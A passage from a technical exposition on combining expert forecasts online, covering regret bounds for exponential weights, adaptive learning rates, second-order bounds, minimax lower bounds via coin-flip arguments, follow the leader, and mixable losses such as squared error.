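Let gₜ be the slope of the loss at the combined forecast. For squared error, gₜ = 2(ŷₜ − yₜ), which is positive when the forecast was too high. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any convex weights q,

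ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − ℓ(Σᵢ qᵢxᵢₜ, yₜ) ≤ gₜŷₜ − Σᵢ qᵢ·gₜxᵢₜ.

Call gₜxᵢₜ the linearised loss of expert i. Summing over the rounds gives

R_T(q) ≤ Σₜ gₜŷₜ − Σᵢ qᵢ (Σₜ gₜxᵢₜ).

The last term is a weighted average of N totals, one per expert, and an average is never below the smallest of the numbers it averages. Hence

R_T(q) ≤ Σₜ gₜŷₜ − minᵢ Σₜ gₜxᵢₜ.

The right-hand side is the regret against the best single expert, measured in linearised losses. It does not depend on q, so a rule that keeps it small has small regret against every fixed combination.

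The forecaster therefore runs exponential weights on the numbers gₜxᵢₜ, and the earlier proof applies again. The linearised loss of the combined forecast is exactly the weighted average of the experts' linearised losses, so step 3 becomes an equality. If the linearised losses lie between −M and M, their interval has length 2M, and the bound is

R_T(q) ≤ ln(N)/η + η(2M)²T/8 = ln(N)/η + ηM²T/2.

The best choice, η = (1/M)·√(2 ln(N)/T), gives

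R_T(q) ≤ M√(2T ln N) for every convex q.

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* contains a more general form of this bound, for experts that forecast only in some rounds. An expert that gives no forecast in a round keeps its weight, and the rule rescales the weights of the others so that their sum does not change. The regret against an expert counts only the rounds in which that expert gave a forecast.

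The slopes gₜ depend on the forecaster's own past choices, so the linearised losses would not be independent random draws even if the outcomes were. The proof still works because it covers every sequence of losses, including those that depend on the weights.

The two rules give different weights on the second day of the example. Both experts lost 4, so the original rule leaves A's weight at 0.31. The combined forecast was 11.24° and the outcome was 12°, so more weight on A, the warmer expert, would have reduced the error. With the same η of 0.1, the gradient version raises A's weight to 0.45.

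For squared error with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −2 and 2, so M = 2. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the average error exceeds that of the best fixed combination by at most 0.136. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes about 184,000 rounds.

The bound on that excess halves when no forecast is negative. Hoeffding's lemma needs only the range of losses within one round, and *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) states the fixed-η bound in terms of that range. With no negative forecasts, all the linearised losses in a round have the same sign, so they span at most 2 rather than 4. The guarantee becomes 0.068 after 1,000 rounds and reaches 0.01 after about 46,000.

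### When the horizon is unknown

The best η depends on the number of rounds T, which a weather service does not fix in advance. The doubling trick avoids this problem by dividing time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each period, the forecaster resets the weights to 1/N and chooses η for that period's length.

The total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in the periods, since no single expert can beat the best expert of every period. If the bound for a period of length n is c√n, the sum is

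c(1 + √2 + √4 + √8 + …) ≤ c√T·√2/(√2 − 1),

or about 3.41 times the bound for a known horizon. The rate is still √T, but the forecaster discards everything it has learned at each restart.

Letting η fall gradually costs less. With ηₜ = √(8 ln(N)/t) and losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret after any number of rounds T is at most

2√(T ln(N)/2) + √(ln(N)/8).

The main term is twice as large as when the horizon is known. The proof needs an extra step because changing η changes all the weights at once, even without new losses. For a similar schedule, Kalnishkan and Vyugin obtain a bound of 2M√(T ln N), about 41% larger than the main term here, but their result requires only the weaker form of convexity described above.

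AdaHedge, an adaptive version of exponential weights, sets η from the data. In step 2, Hoeffding's lemma allowed a cost of up to ηM²/8 per round. The true cost is mₜ + (1/η)·ln(Σᵢ wᵢₜ exp(−ηℓᵢₜ)), which the forecaster can compute after each round and which is often much smaller. AdaHedge adds up these costs and sets η to ln(N) divided by their sum so far. This balances the two terms of the bound as the data arrive, with observed costs in place of worst-case ones. Ballarin and colleagues quote a regret bound of

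S√(T ln N) + S(4/3·ln N + 2),

where S is the largest range of losses within one round. AdaHedge does not need to know S or T.

The table compares the guarantees against the best of ten experts, for losses between 0 and 1.

| Choice of η | Needs to know | Largest average excess after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned to the horizon | T and M | 0.034 |
| AdaHedge | neither | 0.053 |
| Falling like 1/√t | M | 0.068 |
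| Doubling trick | M | 0.116 |

A forecaster can also run several copies of the rule with different learning rates and always follow the copy with the smallest total loss so far. Pfitzner and colleagues point out that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they use an adaptive η instead.

### How the bound depends on the number of experts

With exponential weights, regret grows with the number of experts N only as √(ln N). It grows much faster with earlier and simpler methods. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report that Hannan's 1957 player had an expected regret of N√(3Tm/2), where N is the number of moves available to the player and m the number available to its opponent.

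Another rule weights each expert in proportion to the positive part of the regret against that expert, raised to the power p − 1. For p = 2 and losses between 0 and 1, this rule has no learning rate to tune and its regret is at most √(TN). With p = 2 ln N, the regret bound grows with N as √(ln N), as it does for exponential weights, but with a larger constant.

Online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed for general convex losses in 2003, also competes with the best fixed combination. After each round, the forecaster subtracts η·gₜxᵢₜ from the weight of each expert i. Some of the resulting weights may be negative, or they may not sum to one, so the forecaster then replaces them with the nearest vector of convex weights.

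The proof follows the squared distance from the current weights wₜ to a fixed combination q. Moving to the nearest convex weights never takes the forecaster further from q, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − q‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − q‖² − 2ηgₜ(ŷₜ − Σᵢ qᵢxᵢₜ) + η² Σᵢ (gₜxᵢₜ)².

The middle term contains the linearised regret for the round. Summing over the rounds and rearranging gives

R_T(q) ≤ ‖w₁ − q‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ (gₜxᵢₜ)².

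The bound again has one term that falls as η increases and another that grows with ηT. If the weights start equal, their squared distance to q is at most 1 − 1/N. If each linearised loss lies between −M and M, the sum of the squared losses over the N experts is at most NM² in each round. The best η then gives a regret bound of M√((N − 1)T).

This table shows both bounds per round, for T = 1,000 and M = 1:

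| Number of experts | Exponential weights with the gradient trick | Online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| 133 | 0.099 | 0.363 |

Gradient descent has the better guarantee for two or three experts and exponential weights for four or more. The gradient descent bound includes the sum of the squared linearised losses of all N experts, whereas the exponential weights bound uses Hoeffding's lemma, which depends only on the range of those losses. However, the proof for gradient descent also works for any bounded convex set of weights, including sets with negative weights.

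### Bounds that shrink with the losses

All the bounds so far are the same whether the experts are excellent or terrible, because they use M, the largest possible loss, even if losses near M never occur.

*Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008) sorts regret bounds into three kinds. A zero-order bound depends only on the number of rounds and the largest possible loss, a first-order bound depends on a sum of losses, and a second-order bound depends on a sum of squares.

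Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a first-order bound for exponential weights. If losses lie between 0 and M, and the forecaster knows the best expert's total loss Λ* in advance and tunes η to it, the regret is at most

√(2Λ*M ln N) + M ln N.

If some expert never errs, this bound is M ln N, however long the series. In the temperature example above, with squared errors up to 100, the permitted excess falls from 3.1 to about 1.0 °C², which lowers the bound on RMSE from 2.23 to 1.71 °C. A forecaster who doesn't know Λ* can adjust η using the smallest total loss of any expert so far, but this doubles the main term of the bound.

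To get a second-order bound, return to the variance in Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma replaced it with its largest possible value, M²/4. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead keep vₜ, the variance of the experts' losses in round t under the current weights. If η times the range of the losses is at most 1, the cost of a round is at most (e − 2)ηvₜ, or about 0.72ηvₜ. Their version of exponential weights sets η from the variances observed so far, and its regret is at most

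4√(V ln N) + 4E ln N + 6E,

where V is the sum of the vₜ and E is the largest range of losses in any round. The forecaster needs to know neither E nor T.

A round adds nothing to V if all the experts have the same loss, however large, or if one expert already has all the weight. For example, the main term doesn't grow on a very hot day when every model is equally wrong.

V is the same whichever expert is the comparator, although some experts are harder to compete with than others. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) gives each expert its own learning rate ηᵢ and its own sum of squares. The rule starts a number uᵢ for each expert at 1/N and uses forecasting weights proportional to ηᵢuᵢ. After each round it multiplies uᵢ by 1 + ηᵢrᵢₜ, where rᵢₜ = mₜ − ℓᵢₜ is how much better expert i did than the weighted average.

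The proof is even shorter than the one for exponential weights. The weighted average of the rᵢₜ is zero by definition, so the sum of the uᵢ stays exactly 1 and no uᵢ can exceed 1. For z ≥ −½, ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z². With losses between 0 and 1 and ηᵢ ≤ ½, this gives

0 ≥ ln uᵢ ≥ −ln N + ηᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ − ηᵢ² Σₜ rᵢₜ²,

and therefore

Σₜ rᵢₜ ≤ ln(N)/ηᵢ + ηᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ².

By convexity, the left-hand side is at least the regret against expert i. If the best ηᵢ is at most ½, choosing it makes the right-hand side 2√(ln(N)·Σₜ rᵢₜ²).

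That choice requires knowing the sum of squares in advance. Earlier attempts to adapt to the squared losses of the best expert had difficulty because the best expert can change, which can make the sum fall. Gaillard and colleagues avoid this by tuning each ηᵢ to expert i's own sum, which never falls. Learning all the rates from the data multiplies the bound by a factor that grows only like ln ln T.

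The bound is also smaller for experts that forecast only part of the time. When expert i makes no forecast in a round, the rule sets that expert's loss equal to the forecaster's, so the round adds nothing to the expert's sum of squares. The regret against an expert that forecasts only in winter, for a total of k rounds, is then of order √(k ln N) rather than √(T ln N), up to the same ln ln T factor.

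### Bernstein Online Aggregation

Olivier Wintenberger proposed a related rule, Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014). It keeps the exponential form but adds a penalty for variability. In the adaptive version that Pfitzner and colleagues use, each round ends with these calculations for every expert i:

1. Compute the excess loss eᵢₜ = ℓᵢₜ − mₜ, which is negative if the expert beat the weighted average.
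2. Add 2.2·eᵢₜ² to a running sum Vᵢₜ.
3. Set the learning rate to ηᵢₜ = 1/√Vᵢₜ.
4. Add eᵢₜ + ηᵢₜeᵢₜ² to the expert's running score.
5. Make the next weight proportional to ηᵢₜ·exp(−ηᵢₜ × score).

On the first day of the four-day example, the losses are 9 and 1 and their average is 5, so the excess losses are 4 for A and −4 for B. Both learning rates are 0.169, the scores are 6.70 and −1.30, and A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.21. In degrees Fahrenheit, all the squared errors would be 3.24 times as large, but the learning rates would be smaller by the same factor, so the weights would not change. Exponential weights with a fixed η of 0.1 would give different weights in the two units.

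BOA's regret against expert i is of order √(Σₜ eᵢₜ²), if we treat ln N and ln ln T as constants. The 2014 paper also proves that, for independent draws from one distribution, averaging BOA's successive prediction rules gives a single rule with the best possible guarantee, which no earlier online method had achieved.

With the gradient trick, the excess loss becomes gₜ(xᵢₜ − ŷₜ), and the bound against a fixed combination q is of order

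Σᵢ qᵢ √(Σₜ gₜ²(xᵢₜ − ŷₜ)²).

Experts with no weight in q drop out of this sum. For squared error, Pfitzner and colleagues point out that gₜ² = 4(ŷₜ − yₜ)², which is four times the forecaster's loss. An accurate forecaster therefore has small slopes, which keep the regret low.

This may look circular, because the forecaster's total loss appears in the bound on its own regret. But the circle closes in the forecaster's favour. Suppose no expert's forecast is ever more than D from the combined forecast, and write L* for the total loss of the best fixed combination. The forecaster's total loss is L* + R, where R is its regret against that combination. Apart from smaller terms, the bound of Gaillard and colleagues with well-chosen rates then reads

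R ≤ 4D√((L* + R) ln N),

and solving for R gives

R ≤ 4D√(L* ln N) + 16D² ln N.

Suppose forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, ten experts always stay within 0.2 of the combined forecast, and the forecaster's average squared error over 10,000 rounds is 0.01. With the best learning rates in hindsight, the second-order bound limits the average excess to 0.0012, compared with 0.043 for the bound based on M = 2. If the best combination were perfect, its total loss L* would be zero and the regret would stay below a constant. If its average loss settles at some positive level, L* grows in proportion to T, and this bound still grows like √T, but with a smaller constant.

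## Proofs that no method can do better in general

The rules in the previous section guarantee regret of order √T. For some losses, including absolute error, no rule can guarantee slower growth. The proof uses fair coin flips to generate the outcomes.

### Two experts and a fair coin

Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever came before. Expert A always forecasts 0, expert B always forecasts 1, and the loss is the absolute error |ŷₜ − yₜ|.

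When each outcome is an independent fair coin flip, a forecaster who announces p loses p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so the expected loss is ½ for every p, however the forecaster chose it. Every forecaster's expected loss over T rounds is therefore T/2.

Let K be the number of 1s. Expert A loses K in total and expert B loses T − K, so the better of the two loses T/2 − |K − T/2|. Each expert separately also expects to lose T/2, but the comparator is whichever of them turned out better. Hence

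expected regret = E|K − T/2|.

To find its size, imagine a random walk that starts at zero, moves up one step for each 1 and moves down one step for each 0. After T rounds it is at S = 2K − T, so the expected regret is half the walk's expected distance from zero. Each step has variance 1 and the steps are independent, so S has variance T and a typical distance from zero of about √T. By the central limit theorem, S/√T is close to a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80. This gives

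expected regret ≈ ½·√(2T/π) = √(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.40√T.

A rule's largest regret over all sequences of outcomes is at least its average regret, so for every rule some sequence gives at least this much regret. The argument assumes nothing about the rule, so it applies even to rules with unlimited computing power. No rule can guarantee an average excess below 0.01 before about 1,600 rounds, while exponential weights guarantees it after about 3,500.

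This regret arises only because the best expert is chosen in hindsight, since neither expert has any skill at predicting a fair coin. But regret also grows like √T when one expert really is better. Suppose that T = 10,000 and that the coin lands on 1 with probability either 50.5% or 49.5%, with both cases equally likely beforehand. The forecaster's best strategy is to follow the expert who predicts the more frequent past outcome, but even at the end this is the wrong expert about 16% of the time. The expected regret against the better expert is about 26, or 0.26√T. In a longer series, the expected regret remains about 0.26√T if the coin's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

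### The exact constant for two experts

For two experts, exponential weights guarantees regret of at most √(T ln(2)/2), or 0.59√T, while the coin gives a lower bound of 0.40√T. The minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret any rule can achieve, is close to the lower bound. Koolen (2011), in *Combining strategies efficiently*, proves that it lies between √((T − 1)/(2π)) and √((T + 1)/(2π)). For 100 rounds, that is between 3.97 and 4.01, while exponential weights guarantees at most 5.89.

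The optimal forecaster treats all later outcomes as fair coin tosses. In each round it forecasts the probability that 1s will outnumber 0s in the other T − 1 rounds, counting a tie as half. For T = 3, this gives:

| Outcomes | Forecasts | Forecaster's loss | Better expert's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
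| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The four sequences that start with 0 are mirror images of these. The regret is the same on every sequence, so it equals the expected regret under a fair coin, and no rule can guarantee less. The same reasoning works for any T, although the forecaster must know T in advance.

Koolen also shows that two experts whose 0/1 forecasts may change from round to round are no harder to compete with than these two constant ones. When both experts make the same forecast, the forecaster can copy it and add nothing to the regret, so only the rounds in which they disagree affect the regret. If two such experts disagree on 100 days out of 10,000, and the forecaster knows that number, the minimax regret is about 4 instead of 40.

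A similar result holds when the forecaster knows that the better of the two constant experts will make at most k mistakes. After 2k + 1 rounds, one expert must have made more than k, so the forecaster can follow the other and the regret stops changing. The minimax regret is therefore the same as for a horizon of 2k + 1 rounds, and it lies between √(k/π) and √((k + 1)/π) however long the series continues. This shows that the first-order bounds in the previous section, which grow with the square root of the best expert's loss, have the right rate for absolute error.

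### Fixed mixtures of the two experts

So far the comparator has been the better expert. Allowing fixed mixtures makes no difference here. A mixture with weight q on expert B forecasts q in every round, and its total loss is

(T − K)q + K(1 − q).

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at q = 0 or q = 1, where the mixture is just one of the two experts. More generally, if outcomes are 0 or 1 and forecasts lie between them, the absolute error of a mixture is the weighted average of the experts' errors. No mixture can then beat the best expert, so regret against the best expert equals regret against the best fixed mixture.

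With other losses, a fixed combination may beat every expert. This can only make regret against the best fixed combination larger than regret against the best expert, so any lower bound on regret against the best expert also applies to the best fixed combination.

The size of the lower bound depends on the loss. In the earlier fair-coin example with squared error, always forecasting ½ had an expected regret of only ¼ for every T. The share of 1s typically differs from ½ by an amount of order 1/√T. With absolute error, the best constant forecast in hindsight improves on ½ by that difference per round on average, while with squared error it improves only by the square of the difference, which is of order 1/T. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, show that for a large class of losses the minimax regret against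 N experts is either of order ln N or at least of order √(T ln N).

### Many experts

With N experts, the proof lets coins choose the experts' forecasts as well. Every expert forecasts 0 or 1 at random in each round, independently of the outcomes and of the other experts. Each expert's advantage over T/2 is then half the position of a random walk, and the N walks are independent. The best expert's advantage is half the highest of the N positions, so the expected regret is

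½·E[max of N random walks after T steps] ≈ ½·√T·√(2 ln N) = √(T ln(N)/2).

The factor √(2 ln N) is roughly the largest of N independent standard normal variables. The chance that one such variable exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−x²/2), so among N variables about N·exp(−x²/2) exceed x. This number drops to one at x = √(2 ln N), which is about where the largest should be. Because the normal distribution has thin tails, each further increase in the maximum takes many more experts. Increasing N from 10 to 100 raises √(2 ln N) only from 2.1 to 3.0.

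In the later, fuller version of *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the minimax regret for absolute error is (1 + o(1))·√(T ln(N)/2), where o(1) goes to zero as N and T both grow. Exponential weights has the same upper bound, so in this limit the upper and lower bounds match, including the constant. A gap remains when the number of experts is fixed. The table gives the lower bound from random experts for large T.

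| Number of experts | Lower bound divided by √T | Exponential weights bound divided by √T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.86 |

For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantees regret of at most 33.9, and no rule can guarantee less than about 24. The minimax value may be higher than 24, because random experts aren't always the hardest to compete with. With two experts, for instance, random forecasts agree half the time and lead to regret of only 0.28√T, compared with 0.40√T for a pair that always disagrees.

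The gap explains two statements that seem to conflict. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, calls Hedge, another name for exponential weights, minimax optimal because it considers the limit in which the number of experts also grows. *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE and the exact optimality set of COMB* (2026) cites a proof by Gravin, Peres and Sivan that no rule in the exponential-weights family attains the minimax constant. According to the same paper, Thomas Cover solved the two-expert case exactly, and exact strategies for more experts took another fifty years. The paper itself solves the five-expert case in the limit of long horizons. For a forecasting service, this work can improve only the constant, since the rate is already optimal.

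### Follow the leader

A rule can also do much worse than √T. Follow the leader always uses the expert with the smallest total loss so far, and these losses make it choose wrongly in every round after the first:

| Round | A's loss | B's loss | A's total | B's total | Expert followed | Forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | either | ½ or 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | B | 1 |
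| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1½ | 1 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1½ | 2 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2½ | 2 | A | 1 |

With absolute error, these losses arise if A forecasts ½ in the first round and 0 after that, B always forecasts 1, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. After 1,000 rounds, follow the leader has lost at least 999 and the better expert has lost 499.5, so the regret is about T/2. Exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds loses about 509. The experts' total losses never differ by more than ½, so the method keeps their weights nearly equal and loses only slightly more than ½ per round.

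*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) proves that the regret of follow the leader is at most the number of times another expert overtakes the leader. Here the lead changes in nearly every round. On many kinds of random losses, the lead soon stops changing and follow the leader does well, as the simulations in a later section show.

Hannan fixed this by adding random noise to the totals before choosing the leader. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse a version that draws fresh noise between 0 and √(NT) for each expert in every round. Its expected regret is at most 2√(NT), as long as the outcomes do not depend on the draws. Larger noise makes the choice of expert less sensitive to any single loss, but slows the forecaster in settling on an expert that is clearly better. The bound is the sum of one term for the sensitivity and one for the delay, which are equal at this noise level.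 Noise from a two-sided exponential distribution improves the dependence on N to about √(ln N).

### Forecasts that must be 0 or 1

The previous section showed that any fixed rule that must forecast either 0 or 1 can have regret of at least T/2. Rounding the output of a good rule doesn't avoid this. With two experts that always make opposite 0/1 forecasts, rounding the exponential weights forecast means choosing the expert with more weight, which is the same as following the leader.

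The same result limits Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority vote. If two members always make opposite predictions, the vote can be wrong in all T rounds while the better member is wrong in at most T/2. Any bound on the vote's mistakes must therefore multiply the best member's mistakes by at least 2, whatever the value of β.

Randomising restores the √T guarantee. If the forecaster announces 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the chance of a mistake is |p − y|, so every bound for absolute error becomes a bound on the expected number of mistakes. The outcome must not depend on the current round's draw, because an opponent who saw the announcement first could still make it wrong every time.

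The actual number of mistakes will differ from its expected value. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual number exceeds the sum of the mistake probabilities by at most √(T ln(1/δ)/2). For 1,000 rounds and 95% probability, this is at most 39 extra mistakes, about twice the regret bound of 18.6 for two experts. A forecaster who may announce p itself avoids this error.

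### When the benchmark depends on later forecasts

The lower bounds above assume that the forecaster sees each outcome before the next round. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, study a decision-maker who sees several experts' probabilities of rain each day but may never learn whether it rained. The decision-maker knows only that every expert is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it rains on one third of the days when an expert states a probability of ⅓.

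Calibrated forecasts can contain more information together than separately. Suppose expert 1 states ⅓ for the first two thirds of the period and ⅔ for the last third, while expert 2 states ⅔ for the first third and ⅓ after that. If both are calibrated, it rains on ⅔ of the days in the first third and on ⅓ of the days in the first two thirds. These are the same number of rainy days, so it never rains in the middle third.

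Guo and colleagues therefore use a demanding benchmark, which they call robust. It is the highest total payoff that a fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions can guarantee on every weather sequence consistent with calibration. The rule may use all the experts' forecasts at once, and its designer knows how often each combination of forecasts occurs over the whole period.

No online method can guarantee sublinear regret against this benchmark for every order of forecasts. Suppose the decision-maker earns 1 for each day on which the action matches the weather, and that both experts state ½ throughout the first third of the period. The rest of the period can go in two ways:

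- The forecasts are (½, 0) for one third and (0, ½) for the other. It never rains on those days, because a calibrated expert stated 0. The days with a forecast of ½ must still be half rainy, so it must have rained every day in the first third.
- The forecasts are (½, 1) and then (1, ½). It rains on all of those days, so by the same reasoning it cannot have rained at all in the first third.

During the first third, the decision-maker cannot tell which case applies. If they prepare for rain with probability q on one of those days, the expected regret for that day is 1 − q in the rainy case and q in the dry case. These add up to 1, so over T/3 days the expected regret is at least T/6 in at least one case, even if the decision-maker randomises.

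The decision-maker can achieve regret of order √T if calibration is exact and each day's forecasts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, because it can then estimate from early forecasts how often each combination will occur. The impossibility also depends on hiding the outcomes. If the decision-maker sees the weather after each day, it can achieve sublinear regret against the best fixed rule in hindsight by running a separate copy of exponential weights for each combination of forecasts.

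### Regret against the plain average

Many forecasters can already fall back on the plain average of their experts' forecasts. Keeping the weights equal gives zero regret against it, so a forecaster who switches to learned weights risks doing worse than the average.

For exponential weights, the earlier proof limits this risk after one change. Instead of comparing the total weight W_T with the best expert's weight, compare it with all of them. Because the exponential function is convex, W_T/N is at least exp(−η × the experts' average total loss). The term ln(N)/η then disappears from the bound, and for losses between 0 and 1,

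regret against the average ≤ ηT/8.

With the usual η, the bound on regret against the experts' average loss is half the bound against the best expert. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the forecaster's loss per round is at most 0.017 above the experts' average. For absolute error with 0/1 outcomes, the experts' average loss equals the loss of their average forecast. For other convex losses, the gradient trick gives a corresponding bound against the average forecast.

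The alternating losses that defeat follow the leader bring the regret of exponential weights very close to this limit. With two experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 9.3, and exponential weights loses 9.3 more than the plain average. After each round, exponential weights moves a little weight towards the expert that just did well, which then does badly in the next round.

A smaller η reduces this loss but makes the rule slower to find a good expert. With η at a tenth of its usual value, the bound against the average falls from 9.3 to 0.93, but the bound against the best expert rises from 18.6 to 94. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable for a wide class of rules. The class contains every rule whose weights, for two experts with 0/1 scores, depend only on the difference between their totals. For these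 rules, the worst-case regret against the best expert times the worst-case regret against the average is at least of order T. (They count any regret below 1 as 1.)

The proof uses two sequences. In the first, expert 1 always does better. If the rule takes ρ rounds to raise that expert's weight from at most ½ to at least ⅔, it loses at least ρ/3 to the best expert. In one of those rounds, the weight must rise by at least 1/(6ρ). The second sequence brings the rule to that point and then alternates which expert does better, so that expert 1's weight goes up and down by this amount and is always higher in the rounds when expert 1 does worse. At the end, the experts' totals are equal, and the rule has fallen behind their average by about T/(12ρ). A rule that shifts weight faster has a smaller ρ, so it loses less on the first sequence but more on the second.

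Even-Dar and colleagues prove a weaker statement for rules of any kind. For every constant α > 0 there is a constant β > 0 such that, once T exceeds (150α)², any rule whose regret against the best expert never exceeds α√T has regret of at least β√T against the average on some sequence. This establishes the √T rate, but the β in their proof is tiny, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for α = 1. At that value, the guaranteed shortfall against the average reaches 1 only after about 6 × 10³⁰ rounds. The result for rules based on differences is much more informative for practical horizons.

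A forecaster who cannot accept falling behind the average can use the Phased Aggression algorithm. It takes any rule with regret of at most R against the best expert, gives it a weight of 1/R, and leaves the rest on the plain average. Whenever the best expert gets 2R ahead of the average within the current phase, the algorithm restarts the rule and doubles its weight. By then the rule is at least R ahead of the average. Multiplying this lead by the rule's weight gives the algorithm a guaranteed gain of at least 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. The next phase can lose at most twice the latest of these guaranteed gains, which is 1 more than their sum. The regret against the average therefore never exceeds 1. The regret against the best expert is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1).

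With two experts and 100,000 rounds, that protection raises the guaranteed limit on average excess over the best expert from 0.0019 to 0.032. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because even a rule that is allowed regret of √(T log T)/10 against the best expert must, on some sequence, have regret against the average that grows at least as fast as T^0.02. The ordinary bound of ηT/8 probably gives most users enough protection, and the simplest way to strengthen it is to use a somewhat smaller η.

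Adding the plain average to the pool of experts does not give the same protection, because the usual rules can have regret of order √T against any member of the pool. Giving the average a very large starting weight would help, but to keep the regret against it constant, that weight must be within about 1/T of one and the learning rate must be about 1/T. The regret against the original experts then becomes linear in T.

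Phased Aggression keeps the same guarantees when the fallback is any single fixed combination, such as the weights a service already uses. But no algorithm can guarantee constant regret against both fallbacks for every pair of fallbacks. If the two were expert A alone and expert B alone, constant regret against both would mean constant regret against the better one, which the fair-coin argument shows is impossible.

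## Faster rates for squared error and similar losses

The √T lower bound in the previous section comes from losses such as absolute error, where mixing opposite forecasts may gain nothing. In the earlier example, one expert always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 1. A forecast of ½ has an absolute error of ½, which equals the experts' average loss. Its squared error is ¼, half the experts' average, whichever outcome occurs. With a curved loss, a forecaster who cannot yet tell which expert is better gains by mixing their forecasts, and that gain can offset the extra loss incurred while learning.

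The earlier proof for exponential weights did not use this gain. Its third step replaced the forecaster's loss with the experts' weighted average loss, which for squared error is larger by exactly the spread of the forecasts, Σᵢ wᵢₜ(xᵢₜ − ŷₜ)². Its second step added a term of about η/2 times the variance of the experts' losses. If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, squared error changes at most twice as fast as the forecast, so that variance is at most four times the spread. The added term is then at most about 2η times the spread, so the gain offsets it whenever η is at most ½, and the learning rate no longer has to shrink as T grows.

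### Constant regret against the best expert

A loss is exp-concave if, for some η > 0, exp(−ηℓ(z, y)) is a concave function of the forecast z for every outcome y. For squared error, differentiating twice shows that this holds as long as (z − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). If errors never exceed D, the condition is met for any positive η up to 1/(2D²).

The proof takes a few lines. As before, Wₜ is the total weight before rescaling, and Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ is the weighted average of exp(−ηℓᵢₜ) over the experts. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so

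exp(−ηℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ)) ≥ Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁, or ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) ≤ (ln Wₜ₋₁ − ln Wₜ)/η.

Adding up the rounds cancels everything except the first and last terms. Since W₀ = N and W_T ≥ exp(−ηΛ*), where Λ* is the best expert's total loss,

regret against the best expert ≤ ln(N)/η.

The horizon T does not appear. With ten experts and errors of at most 1, η = ½ gives a total regret of at most 4.6, however long the series. The average excess is below 0.01 after 461 rounds, compared with about 11,500 under the earlier bound. In the earlier temperature example, the permitted excess falls from 3.1 to 0.38 °C², which lowers the bound on RMSE from 2.23 to 1.50 °C. The forecaster does have to know D in advance, because the guarantee fails if η is too large. (Regret can also stay constant because the losses are random, as the simulations in the next section show, but that has nothing to do with curvature.)

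The starting weights need not be equal. If expert i starts with weight πᵢ, the same proof bounds the regret against that expert by ln(1/πᵢ)/η, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use to handle infinitely many experts. Unequal weights can also limit how far the forecaster falls behind the plain average, with a much smaller increase in regret against the best expert than absolute error required. Suppose the plain average joins the pool with a starting weight of ½, and the N experts share the other half equally. With η = ½, regret against the average is at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, and the bound on regret against the best expert rises only from 2 ln N to 2 ln(2N).

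### Mixable losses

The proof needs a forecast ŷ that satisfies

exp(−ηℓ(ŷ, y)) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−ηℓ(xᵢ, y)) for every outcome y.

A loss ℓ is η-mixable if, for any weights wᵢ on the experts' forecasts pᵢ, some forecast p satisfies exp(−ηℓ(p, y)) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−ηℓ(pᵢ, y)) for every outcome y. It is η-exp-concave if the weighted average of the forecasts always satisfies this inequality. Every exp-concave loss is therefore mixable, possibly with a larger η, which gives a smaller regret bound.

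Squared error on [0, 1] is 2-mixable, which cuts the regret bound from 2 ln N to ½ ln N. The forecast that achieves this is

ŷ = ½ + ¼ ln( Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−2(1 − xᵢ)²) / Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−2xᵢ²) ),

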